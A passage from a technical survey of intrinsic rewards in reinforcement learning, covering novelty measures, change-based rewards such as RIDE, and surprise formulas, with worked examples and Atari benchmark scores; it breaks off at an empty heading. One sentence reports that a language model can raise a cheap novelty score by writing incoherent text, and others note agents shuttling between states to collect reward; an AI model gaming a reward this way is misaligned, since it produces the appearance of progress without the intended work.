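Other methods measure similarity directly, as a distance between the stimulus and the agent's memories. Wu describes Macedo and Cardoso's exploring agents, which represent each object as a string of digits. The distance between two objects is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their strings differ. For example, 1011010 and 1001011 differ at two positions, so their distance is 2. Novelty is the smallest distance from the new object to any object in memory. This measure ignores frequency and recency, because an object's novelty stays at zero after a single encounter.

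Saunders and Gero's design agents score a pattern's novelty by how poorly it fits a self-organising map of earlier patterns, then apply a curve that favours moderate scores. Each encounter changes the map only slightly, so a pattern has to recur before it stops being novel. The novelty score therefore depends partly on how often a pattern has appeared, as well as on its similarity to earlier patterns.

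Distances can also miss new combinations. Barto and colleagues describe Kohonen's "novelty filter", which stores stimuli as lists of numbers and subtracts from a new stimulus whatever a mixture of the stored lists can reproduce. The remainder is the novelty. Suppose the agent has stored a green hat as (1, 0, 0) and a red scarf as (0, 1, 0). Someone wearing both is (1, 1, 0), the sum of the two, so the outfit has no novelty. If the person also carries an umbrella, (0, 0, 1) remains. The filter therefore detects absolute novelty but not relative novelty.

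The elliptic bonus works on a related principle but also counts. It describes each stimulus by a list of features $\phi$ and gives the reward

$$\phi^{\top} C^{-1} \phi, \qquad C = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over earlier stimuli, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The reward is large when the stimulus points in a direction that few earlier stimuli shared. If each state has a feature of its own, the formula reduces to $1/(N + \lambda)$. E3B, one of the methods in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction*, computes this bonus within a single episode.

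A distance is only as good as the features that go into it. Badia and colleagues learn theirs by training a network to work out, from two consecutive observations, which action the agent took between them. Details that the agent's actions do not affect are no help in this task, so the network tends to leave them out. For each new observation the program finds the nearest neighbours among the episode's earlier observations and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to a kind of count:

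$$\text{weight} = \frac{\epsilon}{d^2/d_m^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \text{reward} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{sum of weights}} + c}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the neighbour, $d_m^2$ is a running average of squared distances to the furthest of the neighbours, and both $\epsilon$ and $c$ are 0.001. An exact repeat has a weight of 1, while a neighbour at the typical distance has a weight of about 0.001. With ten neighbours at the typical distance the reward is about 10, and replacing one of them with an exact repeat lowers it to about 1.

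To test the features, Badia and colleagues built a maze whose walls change colour at random at every step, so the agent almost never sees the same image twice. With learned features, the agent explored each maze branch by branch. With random features, it only learned not to hit the walls, because moving back and forth between two squares was enough to produce new images.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) counts an observation as novel if the agent would need more than $k$ steps to reach it, even from the nearest observation in its episodic memory. Since the program has no map, it trains a network on pairs of observations from the agent's own path to output a value near 1 for pairs at most $k$ steps apart and near 0 for pairs much further apart. The program then applies the network to the current observation paired with each memory and takes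 the 90th percentile of the outputs, because the maximum is too sensitive to single errors. To get the reward, it subtracts this percentile from 0.5 and multiplies the result by a constant. With a constant of 1, a percentile value of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.4, and a value of 0.9 gives −0.4.

The program stores an observation only if its reward passes a threshold. Otherwise the previous step would always be in memory, and no new observation would be more than one step from it. In mazes without any task reward, this agent covered at least four times as much ground as one that used prediction error. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) objects that the method rewards an agent for walking to the end of an empty dead end, because the end is many steps away, even though the agent can see from the entrance that nothing is there. This criticism is fair if distance in steps is meant to stand in for information,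 but less so if it is meant to measure novelty, since the agent has never been to the end.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation needs neither a tally nor a store of memories. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, set it up in four steps:

1. The program creates a neural network with random connection strengths, called the target, and never trains it. The target turns any observation into a list of numbers.
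2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same observation and tries to produce the same list.
3. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the two lists.
4. The program trains the predictor on the observation, which reduces the error for it and for others like it.

Suppose the target's output is (0.3, −0.8) and the predictor's is (0.1, −0.2). The reward is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.40$. After some training on similar observations, the predictor's output might be (0.28, −0.7), and the reward falls to about 0.01. The target's outputs are arbitrary but fixed, and the predictor learns to match them first on the observations it receives most often.

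Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on images of handwritten digits, using many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. They then measured its error on new examples of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit grew, as a count-based measure of novelty would.

The prediction error in random network distillation measures novelty rather than surprise, because the predictor receives the same stimulus whose features it must reproduce and forecasts nothing from earlier stimuli. If an alarm clock failed to ring, for example, the silence would be surprising, but the error would be low because a quiet bedroom is familiar. The predictor's connection strengths act as a compressed memory of what the agent has met. Burda and colleagues also built a version that measures surprise, in which the predictor receives the previous observation and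 action and has to predict the target's output for the next observation. It averaged 400 points on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation, largely because the game's random element kept its errors high.

The method combines frequency and similarity in one number, so the designer cannot separate them, and it does not deliberately account for recency. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the result depends on a suitable choice of the target's random weights, and that the reward disappears once the predictor has learned to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses the inconsistency of the rewards by drawing each target output from a normal distribution instead of using a fixed value, which allows an exact analysis of how the reward declines.

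### Scores on hard exploration games

Much of this work uses a few Atari games in which random play almost never scores. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. In 2016, an agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained with pseudo-counts reached 15 rooms, and one run scored 6,600 points. Burda and colleagues give that work's average score as 3,700, below the human average of 4,753. Random network distillation was the first method to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and one run found all 24 rooms.

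| Game | Average human | Burda and colleagues, 2018 | Badia and colleagues, 2020 | Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 8,152 | 10,400 | 196,312 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,464 | −3 | 8,400 | 101,972 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 | 1,859 | 1,700 | 6,436 |

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), the source of the last column, uses random network distillation without turning it into a reward. The program runs many copies of the game in parallel with random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the saved position of the surviving copy with the most points, breaking ties by the highest distillation error. A second stage trains an agent on the routes this search finds. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the tie-breaker, exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge* failed.

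The columns are not directly comparable. Burda and colleagues used about 2 billion frames and Badia and colleagues used 35 billion. Mhammedi and Cohan's search needed at most 600 million, though their second stage needed far more. Their search also has to be able to return the game to any saved position, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for a physical robot.

The games are still hard for agents without that ability and with less experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that random network distillation needed 50 million steps to make real progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) compared agents on ten difficult games at 200 million frames. No agent scored above zero on *Pitfall!*, and humans did at least as well as every agent on five of the ten games.

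### Novelty for language models

Counting has the same problem with language models as with cameras, because two long answers almost never match word for word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that measures that take little compute count unusual wording as exploration, so a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. Most recent measures therefore don't compare answers by their wording.

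Many novelty measures for language models use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies the elliptic bonus to these states because plain counts do not suit such large spaces and distillation needs extra networks. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) does use extra networks, training a small predictor for each layer of the model to match a fixed random target. Its method trains one model with the novelty reward and a separate student model on the task. The student outperformed the model it started from even when the weight on novelty was very large, and the method outperformed standard training with other novelty rewards too.

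*Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often a state has been visited with a coin-flipping network. At each visit to a state, the program flips a virtual coin, worth +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the result. Since the flips are random, the best prediction is the average of all flips for that state. The square of this average is 1 after one visit and about $1/N$, on average, after $N$ visits, so the program can estimate the count from the network's output without keeping a table. The method then discards some of the rewards, because a model that gets a small novelty reward at every word explores aimlessly.

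Another approach is to reward novel answers only if they are correct. *ExTra* (2026) stores the model's earlier answers to each question as lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares each new answer with them to determine its novelty reward.

For agents that use software, novelty can be measured from the code the program runs. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) rewards an agent with 1 when its action makes the application run code that has not run before, and 0 otherwise. This measures only complete novelty, so an action gets no reward for running code that is rarely run or has not run for a long time.

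Language models may not always need such rewards. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a search agent an extra 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of pages that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The agent trained without the bonus extended its abilities further than the agent trained with it. This evidence is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps. But the paper plausibly suggests that the bonus had little to add because the untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem.

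### Representation, memory span and scale

An implementer first has to decide which differences the score should count. A score computed on raw images counts every difference, even a changing clock in the corner of the screen. Badia and colleagues suspect that the timer in *Pitfall!* made familiar rooms look new to their agent. Features learned from the agent's actions should leave out a timer, but if they are learned from consecutive observations, they can miss the effects of actions that take longer to work. Lintunen and Machado's agent learns from observations several steps apart, which reduces this problem. Even with better features, an implementer still needs to check for noise, because a count rewards random variety. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a case where this reward draws an agent away from an informative inspection.

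The best memory span seems to depend on the task. Badia and colleagues tested a simple version of their agent with and without the lifelong factor. It scored 8,700 with the factor and 3,000 without it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but 9,400 with it and 15,200 without it in *Pitfall!*, where scores varied widely between runs. One possible reason is that the rooms in *Pitfall!* look alike, so a lifelong memory registers little novelty in each new room. Unlike an episodic memory, the code-coverage reward is designed so that a state never becomes novel twice, since an agent could otherwise collect rewards by cycling through a few states. That suits a search for new behaviour in an application, where the agent gains nothing from a screen it already knows, but an agent that has to cross known rooms to reach unknown ones may need the reward to return.

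Scale matters because the agent usually adds the intrinsic reward, times a weight, to the task's reward. Novelty scores shrink with experience and differ between tasks, so a weight that works for one task or stage of training may fail for another. Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its discounted sum. They also standardise the observations, since a fixed random target cannot adapt to inputs that are too large or too small. Badia and colleagues found that a weight of 0.3 did better on average than 0.2 or 0.5 on hard exploration games. But in *Pong*, where task rewards are frequent, their agent with a single weight scored −9.4, against 20.9 without the novelty reward. A version that learned policies for 32 weights at once, including zero, scored 19.6. For language models, *ExTra* adds novelty only after the training method has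 standardised the task reward, because adding it earlier distorts the signal for correct answers. Mhammedi and Cohan's search does not depend on scale, because it uses the distillation error only to break ties, which requires only the order of the scores.

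## Measuring change

Change is the easiest of the four variables to compute. The agent keeps a copy of its last observation, $x_{t-1}$, and measures how far the current one, $x_t$, is from it:

$$\text{change}_t = d(x_t, x_{t-1})$$

Measuring change this way requires neither training nor a long memory. The designer mainly has to choose the distance $d$, and a poor choice can make the agent prefer the wrong things.

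### The choice of distance

Suppose a robot's camera produces images of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A television in view shows static, so 1,000 pixels each jump by 0.5 at every step. In a corner of the image a door opens, and 50 pixels change by 0.4. Four distances give these scores:

| Distance | Static | Door |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences at all pixels | 500 | 20 |
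| Euclidean distance (square root of the summed squares) | 15.8 | 2.8 |
| Largest difference at any one pixel | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Distance between lists of the form (television on, door open) | 0 | 1 |

Only the last distance ranks the door higher, and it needs a program that can already recognise doors and televisions.

The problem also arises without noise. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent on a grid that contains a key. The observation gives each cell a number for its contents, for example 10 for the agent and 5 for the key. If an empty cell is 0, one step to a neighbouring cell changes two numbers by 10, a Euclidean distance of 14.1, while picking up the key changes one number by 5. An agent rewarded for this distance prefers walking around to picking up the key. Swapping the two numbers would give a distance of 10 for picking up the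 key and 7.1 for a step.

### Change as the error of a fixed forecast

Wu remarks that change can be seen as the error of a predictor that always forecasts that the next observation will equal the current one. If the forecast for $x_t$ is $x_{t-1}$, the distance between forecast and outcome is the change, $d(x_t, x_{t-1})$. So change is a form of surprisingness with a very crude predictive model.

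This model cannot learn. Suppose a light blinks on and off at every step. A predictor that learns would pick up the pattern after a few blinks, and its error would fall to zero. The no-change predictor makes the same error at every blink, so the light's score stays high. If the light then stops blinking, the score falls to zero, although the stop would surprise someone who knew the pattern.

Researchers have studied change far less than novelty or surprisingness as an intrinsic reward, though more than incongruity. Wu's table of models has one entry under change, and the survey by Sun and colleagues covers only one reward in its section on change. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026) analyses rewards based on counts, prediction error, empowerment and information gain, but not change. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025)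 argues that an intrinsic reward should fade to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings behave. A reward for raw change does not fade in this way, which may be why few researchers have used one.

### Events and their novelty

One way to stop the blinking light from scoring high is to measure how novel a change is instead of how large it is. Merrick and Maher do this for the game characters whose habituating memory came up under novelty. Merrick (2008), in *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds*, gives the details. Players keep adding objects to these worlds, so the number of things a character senses varies, and each sensation has a label to allow comparison between steps. The difference between two successive states is an event, which the program builds from three rules:

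- A sensation that has just appeared enters the event with its full value.
- A sensation that has disappeared enters with minus its old value.
- A sensation present both times enters with the difference, or drops out if there is none.

For example, a blacksmith senses (place 3, ore 2), forges a sword, then senses (place 3, ore 1, sword 1). The event is the difference between the two observations, (ore −1, sword +1). Forging a sword somewhere else would give the same event, so the blacksmith can recognise the task wherever it occurs.

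A blinking light produces only two events, light +1 and light −1. With the simple habituation rule used earlier, the novelty of each event falls from 1 and then stays between about 0.09 and 0.18.

Human players cause random events that are highly novel but teach a game character little. Merrick and Maher therefore pass the novelty score through a Wundt curve, which gives the highest reward to moderately novel events. Merrick also tested a second motive, based on the character's learning error, that keeps the character on a task until it has a stable way of doing it. Characters with this motive adapted better than those that sought only interesting events, so a reward for novel changes can fade before an agent has learned to produce them.

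The same idea works outside games. According to Wu, reconfigurable robots have used it to explore changes in their own structure. *Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents* describes a trial in a virtual meeting room that learns from its users' behaviour and uses the curiosity score to choose which examples to learn from.

### Moving attention to where a change happened

The robot in *Curiosity driven exploration of sensory-motor mappings* (Karaoguz, Potapova and colleagues, 2011) responds to a change by practising more where it occurred, but does not score the change. A motorised laser points at a whiteboard, and a camera detects the red dot. The robot learns which laser direction puts the dot at which point in the image, storing examples as links. At each step it uses the nearest link as a prediction, and if the error exceeds a threshold, it stores a new link. It also discards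 old links that no longer give successful predictions.

The robot chooses its next horizontal laser angle at random from a normal distribution. The centre is the average position of the last three new links, and the spread is

$$\sigma = \sigma_0 + k_b\, t_b + k_f\,(t_f - s_r)^2$$

Here $t_b$ is the number of steps since the robot last stored a link, and $s_r$ is the recent success rate of predictions in the region around the centre. After each prediction, $s_r$ moves a fifth of the way towards 1 for a success or towards 0 for a failure. The constants are $\sigma_0 = 0.03$, $k_b = 0.05$, $k_f = 8$ and $t_f = 0.4$, on a scale where the whole range of angles has length 1. The bracket is set to zero when $s_r$ is above 0.4, and the spread cannot exceed 1.

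| Situation | Steps since last new link | Success rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has learned the region and nothing has changed | 5 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Someone has just moved the board | 0 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| The region is noisy and new links keep failing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The second term widens the search when there is nothing new to learn, much like boredom. A change resets it to zero, and because the success rate is still high, the robot concentrates on a narrow area and tests its new links there. The spread stays narrow if the links work, but if the area is pure noise, the success rate drops sharply and the robot looks elsewhere. The centre is less precise than the spread, because a single new link moves the average only a third of the way to the place that changed.

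After 200 steps of learning, Karaoguz and colleagues put a second, slanted board over the right side of the scene, and at step 600 they removed it. The share of samples from the right-hand third rose to as much as 60% after the first change and 80% after the second. With a rival method, which samples where links are sparse, the share fell below 20% and then to 10%, because new links on the altered side made the left side sparse by comparison. The researchers measured where the robot practised, and say more analysis is needed to confirm that it relearned faster.

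Wu lists this model under change, and his remark about the no-change predictor refers to it. The board did change, but the robot compares the dot with links it learned earlier, often many steps before, and so detects surprisingness by the definitions used here.

### The impact reward

The best-known reward for change comes from Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*. It is the distance between successive observations in a learned set of features $\phi$, divided by the square root of an episodic count:

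$$\text{reward} = \frac{\lVert \phi(x_t) - \phi(x_{t-1}) \rVert}{\sqrt{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. The features come from the same action-guessing task that Badia and colleagues use, with a second network that predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The reward is not used in this training, because otherwise the program could raise its reward by learning features that lie far apart, whatever the agent did.

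Pathak and colleagues proposed the same features in 2017, but rewarded the distance between the predicted and actual next features. Raileanu and Rocktäschel replaced the prediction with the current features, so their reward is the error of Wu's no-change predictor, computed on features instead of pixels.

The count is meant to stop an agent from making its own blinking light by moving back and forth between two states. If the states are 0.9 apart and the agent moves between them for 100 steps, it earns a total reward of 90 without the count and about 23 with it. In the tests, the agent without the count got stuck in this way and visited at most ten different states in an episode, while the full version eventually visited about 100. Neither the count alone nor the full formula with raw observations in place of learned features solved any of the tasks.

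Most of the tests used MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds in which the program builds a new maze for every episode. In one test the agents had 200 steps to get through a row of ten rooms and received no task reward. The table shows the furthest room each agent reached after 50 million frames of training.

| Reward | Same maze every time | New maze every time |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 10th | 10th |
| Pseudo-counts | 9th | 4th |
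| Random network distillation | 9th | 3rd |
| Learned prediction error | 6th | 2nd |

In a new maze nearly every state is new, so novelty scores hardly differ between actions. The impact reward did differ in a similar maze, averaging 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning, while the prediction-error reward was between 0.005 and 0.006 for all three. The impact agent also succeeded on the hardest MiniGrid tasks, where the other agents had earned no reward after 100 million frames.

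The advantage was much smaller in worlds that stay the same. On a fixed version of one hard maze, pseudo-counts and random network distillation also succeeded, and in the first-person game *VizDoom* the impact reward only matched prediction error. The comparisons were also with methods from 2016 to 2018, and later work has changed the formula. NovelD still compares neighbouring states, but by their novelty instead of their features. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) points out that NovelD does not explicitly use information about the past.

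Parisi and colleagues went back to counting changes, much as Merrick and Maher had done. Their reward is

$$\frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

where $N(s')$ counts visits to the new state and $N(c)$ counts how often the same change has occurred. If the agent has reached a state three times and picked up a key twice, picking it up earns 0.2. A state with the same count, reached by a kind of move the agent has made 500 times, earns about 0.002. Their agent first explored many environments without a task, and then used what it had learned to explore new ones. It did better than earlier methods, or about as well, in several environments it had not seen before.

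Parisi and colleagues also found a fault in episodic counts, which start afresh every episode. Suppose an agent starts each episode at A and can go either to B, from which it can shuttle to C and back, or to D, a dead end. B and C look new again every episode, so shuttling between them always gives more reward than going to D, and the agent never learns to visit D. Parisi and colleagues instead reset the counts at random moments, on average no more than once every 100 steps for a typical setting.

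The resets keep the reward from vanishing, which Parisi and colleagues need because their agent has no other reward while it learns to explore. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also consider it an advantage that their reward stays high late in training. This conflicts with the view that a good intrinsic reward should fade. A lasting reward is useful when the agent faces a new maze every time, because there is always something left to find, but in a fixed and fully explored world it only distracts the agent from its task.

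### Changes the agent causes

The distance between two observations does not depend on what caused the difference. A robot standing still beside a busy road therefore gets a high score for change. If the reward is meant to teach the robot what it can do, the designer has to exclude changes caused by the traffic from the score.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel rely on their features to leave out whatever the agent's actions do not affect. They also describe a 2019 method by Marino and colleagues that rewards changes only in the part of the observation outside the robot's body, which requires the designer to know where the body ends. A more direct method would be to predict what the agent would have observed if it had done nothing, and measure the distance from that. But this requires a good predictive model, so change would no longer be quick to compute.

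To test for noise, Raileanu and Rocktäschel added a ball that took on a random colour whenever the agent performed a certain action. The agent rewarded for prediction error was drawn to the ball and the one rewarded with pseudo-counts learned more slowly, but the one rewarded for impact coped. This is encouraging, but their argument does not explain it, because the agent causes the colour change, and the new colour is a good clue to which action it took. The features could well include the colour, so the result may not hold in other environments.

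Some changes an agent causes are unwanted. In a test with moving obstacles, chasing them brought large intrinsic rewards, but a penalty of 1 per collision was enough to teach the agent to avoid them. Without such a penalty, nothing in the reward distinguishes opening a door from breaking it. For some tasks, agents should not be rewarded for change at all. Sun and colleagues describe a method by Berseth's group that rewards an agent for staying in familiar, stable states. Agents trained with it learned to keep their balance while walking.

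An agent that filters out changes it didn't cause would also miss some it should notice. Karaoguz's robot had to notice a board that someone else had moved, and a person notices when the refrigerator's hum stops.

### The choice of time step

The score also depends on how often the agent observes. Suppose a sliding door takes two seconds to open, and one feature rises steadily from 0 to 1 as it does. An agent that looks once every two seconds records a change of 1. An agent that looks 30 times per second records 60 changes of 1/60 each. These changes add up to 1, but designers commonly use squared distances, which add up to only 1/60, so slow events almost disappear from the score.

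Noise, however, adds up with every step. If the camera adds a random difference of 0.02 at each step, sixty steps contribute 1.2, more than the door does. Looking less often reduces this total but can hide real events. If a light is on for one second and off for the next, an agent that looks every two seconds may always see it on.

A designer can also keep the fast observations and compare each with one from several steps earlier, although a door that opens and closes again in between will then score zero. In their experiments on image-based games, Raileanu and Rocktäschel had the agent repeat each action four times during training, which gives each action more time to have a visible effect. Before training an agent on change, it helps to compute the score on one recording at several step lengths and check whether the events that matter still score highest.

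## Measuring surprisingness

A program measures surprisingness by comparing each stimulus with a forecast that the agent's predictive model made from earlier stimuli. Researchers use the word "surprise" for at least three results of this comparison. Prediction error is how far the stimulus lies from the forecast, surprisal is how improbable it was according to the forecast, and Bayesian surprise is how much it changes the agent's beliefs. These measures can rank the same events in different orders, so readers need to know the formula behind a "surprise reward" to judge it.

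### Three formulas

Prediction error needs the simplest model, which outputs a single value $\hat{x}_t$. The error is the distance $\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert$, or its square. Barto and colleagues point out that theories of animal learning already treat such an error as surprise. In Rescorla and Wagner's model of conditioning, each signal, such as a tone or a light, has a strength as a predictor of a shock. The animal's expectation of the shock, $V$, is the sum of the strengths of all signals present. Each strength then changes in proportion to $\lambda - V$, where $\lambda$ is the maximum total strength the shock can support. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and a tone already has a strength of 0.9. If a light now always accompanies the tone, the error is only 0.1, so the light gains very little strength even though the shock always follows it. Experiments on animals show the same effect, called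 blocking.

A single predicted value cannot represent several possible outcomes. If a ball at a fork rolls left (−1) or right (+1) equally often, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0. The ball never goes there, and the error is 1 every time.

Surprisal requires a model that gives probabilities:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log P(x_t \mid \text{earlier stimuli})$$

The ball's surprisal is 1 bit whichever way it rolls. The average surprisal of a forecast's outcomes, if the forecast is correct, is its entropy. For a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, the model gives a probability density instead. If the density is a normal distribution with mean $\hat{x}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

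$$\text{surprisal} = \frac{(x - \hat{x})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). With a fixed $\sigma$, this is the squared prediction error apart from two constants. If the model also learns $\sigma$, surprisal takes into account how large an error the agent expected. An error of two degrees gives 8.2 nats when $\sigma$ is half a degree, but only 2.1 nats when $\sigma$ is two degrees.

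The second term can make surprisal negative, because a density can exceed 1. A perfect forecast with $\sigma = 0.1$, for example, has a surprisal of −1.4 nats. If surprisal is the reward and it is negative at every step, the agent may learn to end its episodes early. The second term also depends on the units, so switching from metres to centimetres adds $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, to the surprisal of every length.

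For Bayesian surprise, the agent needs beliefs about how the world works, in the form of a probability $P(M)$ for each hypothesis $M$. When data $D$ arrive, Bayes' rule turns these into new beliefs $P(M \mid D)$. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

$$\text{Bayesian surprise} = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\, \log \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}$$

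This average uses the new beliefs as weights. Using the old beliefs instead gives a different number. The result is zero if the data leave every belief unchanged. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow" when the logarithm has base 2.

| Quantity | What the model supplies | Work for each stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | One expected value | One forecast and a subtraction |
| Surprisal | A probability for what happened | One forecast and a logarithm |
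| Bayesian surprise | Probabilities for hypotheses | One update of the beliefs and a comparison with the old ones |

The update usually takes the most computation, because a program can carry it out exactly only for a short list of hypotheses or a few convenient families of distributions. Barto and colleagues note that a prediction error exists before the agent learns and drives the learning, whereas Bayesian surprise results from it.

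### One coin, two agents

Suppose two agents each see a coin land heads. Neither knows the coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, so each represents its beliefs about $\theta$ with a beta distribution. Beta($a$, $b$) gives heads a probability of $a/(a+b)$. Each head adds 1 to $a$, and each tail adds 1 to $b$. The first agent has no experience and starts with Beta(1,1), which treats every value of $\theta$ as equally likely. The second has long experience of a fair coin and starts with Beta(50,50), which concentrates its beliefs near 0.5.

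Both agents give heads a probability of 0.5, so the surprisal is 1 bit for each. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the prediction error is 0.5 for each as well. For Bayesian surprise, Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in each value of $\theta$ by $\theta/0.5$, so the ratio inside the logarithm is $2\theta$. The inexperienced agent's new beliefs, Beta(2,1), have the density $2\theta$, which gives

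$$\int_0^1 2\theta \ln(2\theta)\, d\theta = \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.193 \text{ nats}$$

The experienced agent's new beliefs, Beta(51,50), still cluster around 0.5, where $\ln(2\theta)$ is close to zero, so the average of $\ln(2\theta)$ is only about 0.005. The toss moved the first agent's estimate of $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.667 and the experienced agent's from 0.5 to 0.505.

| Beliefs before the toss | Outcome | Prediction error | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
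|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | Heads | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.193 nats |
| Beta(50,50) | Heads | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.005 nats |
| Beta(99,1) | Tails | 0.99 | 6.6 bits | 0.418 nats |

Surprisal therefore measures how improbable the outcome was, and Bayesian surprise how much the agent learned from it. The two are linked by an identity that follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{Bayesian surprise} = \text{surprisal} - \text{average surprisal under the new beliefs}$$

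The last term is the surprisal of the same outcome under each hypothesis, averaged with the new beliefs as weights. It is 0.5 nats for the inexperienced agent and 0.688 for the experienced one, while the surprisal is 0.693 for both. Bayesian surprise is thus the part of the surprisal that learning can remove. When there is a fixed list of possible outcomes, Bayesian surprise can never be larger than the surprisal, so an agent cannot learn much from an event it was nearly certain of. It may also learn nothing from a very improbable event. Itti and Baldi give the example of data that are equally improbable under both of an observer's hypotheses, and so do not help the observer choose between them.

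The figure of 0.193 depends on two implementation choices. Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over the old beliefs, gives 0.307 nats for the inexperienced agent, though still about 0.005 for the experienced one. Comparing the inexperienced agent's forecasts for the next toss instead of its beliefs about $\theta$ gives 0.057 nats, as the forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.667.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 formulas and sorts them by what they measure. One category covers mismatches between a prediction and an observation, another covers information gain, including Bayesian surprise, and a third covers the probability that the world has just changed. Suppose the agent with Beta(99,1) thinks there is a 1% chance before each toss that someone swaps the coin for one with an unknown $\theta$. Tails has a probability of 0.5 after a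 swap and 0.01 otherwise, so after seeing tails, the agent should raise the chance of a swap to about 34%. Seeing heads would not change the other two agents' estimates of that chance, because both give heads a probability of 0.5 with or without a swap.

Definitions in the remaining category correct for the agent's confidence. One of them measures how far the agent's current beliefs are from what a complete beginner would conclude from this one toss. It gives about 0.31 nats for the inexperienced agent and 1.59 for the experienced one, the opposite order from Bayesian surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove that some of the 18 definitions are indistinguishable under certain conditions, so an experiment that seems to support one formula may support several.

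### Surprise relative to the likeliest outcome

Another problem with surprisal is that it can be high when nobody would feel surprised. Macedo (2009), in *Artificial Surprise*, describes an agent, built with Cardoso, that explores a simulated town and guesses what each building is for from its shape. Its first measure of surprise was $1 - P(E)$, where $E$ is the event that occurred. If three candidates in an election have equal chances, this gives 0.67 whoever wins, although the result should surprise no one. Macedo and Cardoso therefore changed the formula to

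$$\text{surprise} = \log_2\left(1 + P(E_h) - P(E)\right)$$

where $E_h$ is the most probable event. The surprise is now zero for each of the three candidates, and it can never exceed 1.

Suppose the agent expects a building to be a hotel with probability 0.66, a church with 0.30 and a post office with 0.04:

| The building turns out to be | $1 - P(E)$ | Surprisal in bits | Macedo and Cardoso's measure |
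|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A church | 0.70 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| A post office | 0.96 | 4.64 | 0.70 |

Before visiting a building, the agent can estimate how surprising it will be by taking the probability-weighted average of the last column, here 0.16. If it has no other motives, the agent goes to the object with the highest combined actual and expected surprise.

The formula suits simulations of human feeling better than exploration. An agent that knows nothing about a building may give every possible use the same probability, so nothing it finds there can surprise it. Bayesian surprise is more useful in that situation, because an agent with no experience has the most to learn.

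Macedo also separates active expectations, which the agent works out in advance, from passive ones, which it works out only after the event. An agent that sees round windows may not have forecast any windows, but it can still work out from memory that 67% of windows are rectangular and 22% square. A program can also compute surprisal after the event, since it needs only the probability of what happened.

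When a stimulus has several unexpected features, Macedo and Cardoso add up the surprises. An agent that is certain of finding a hotel with a steep roof, and finds a home with a flat one, has a total surprise of 2. Their coauthors Lorini and Castelfranchi object that this overcounts if the agent knows that flat roofs usually belong to homes, because seeing the roof should make the home less surprising. Surprisals avoid this problem if the program computes each one given the features it has already processed. Their sum is then the surprisal of the whole stimulus, regardless of the order in which the program processes the features.

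### Prediction error as a reward

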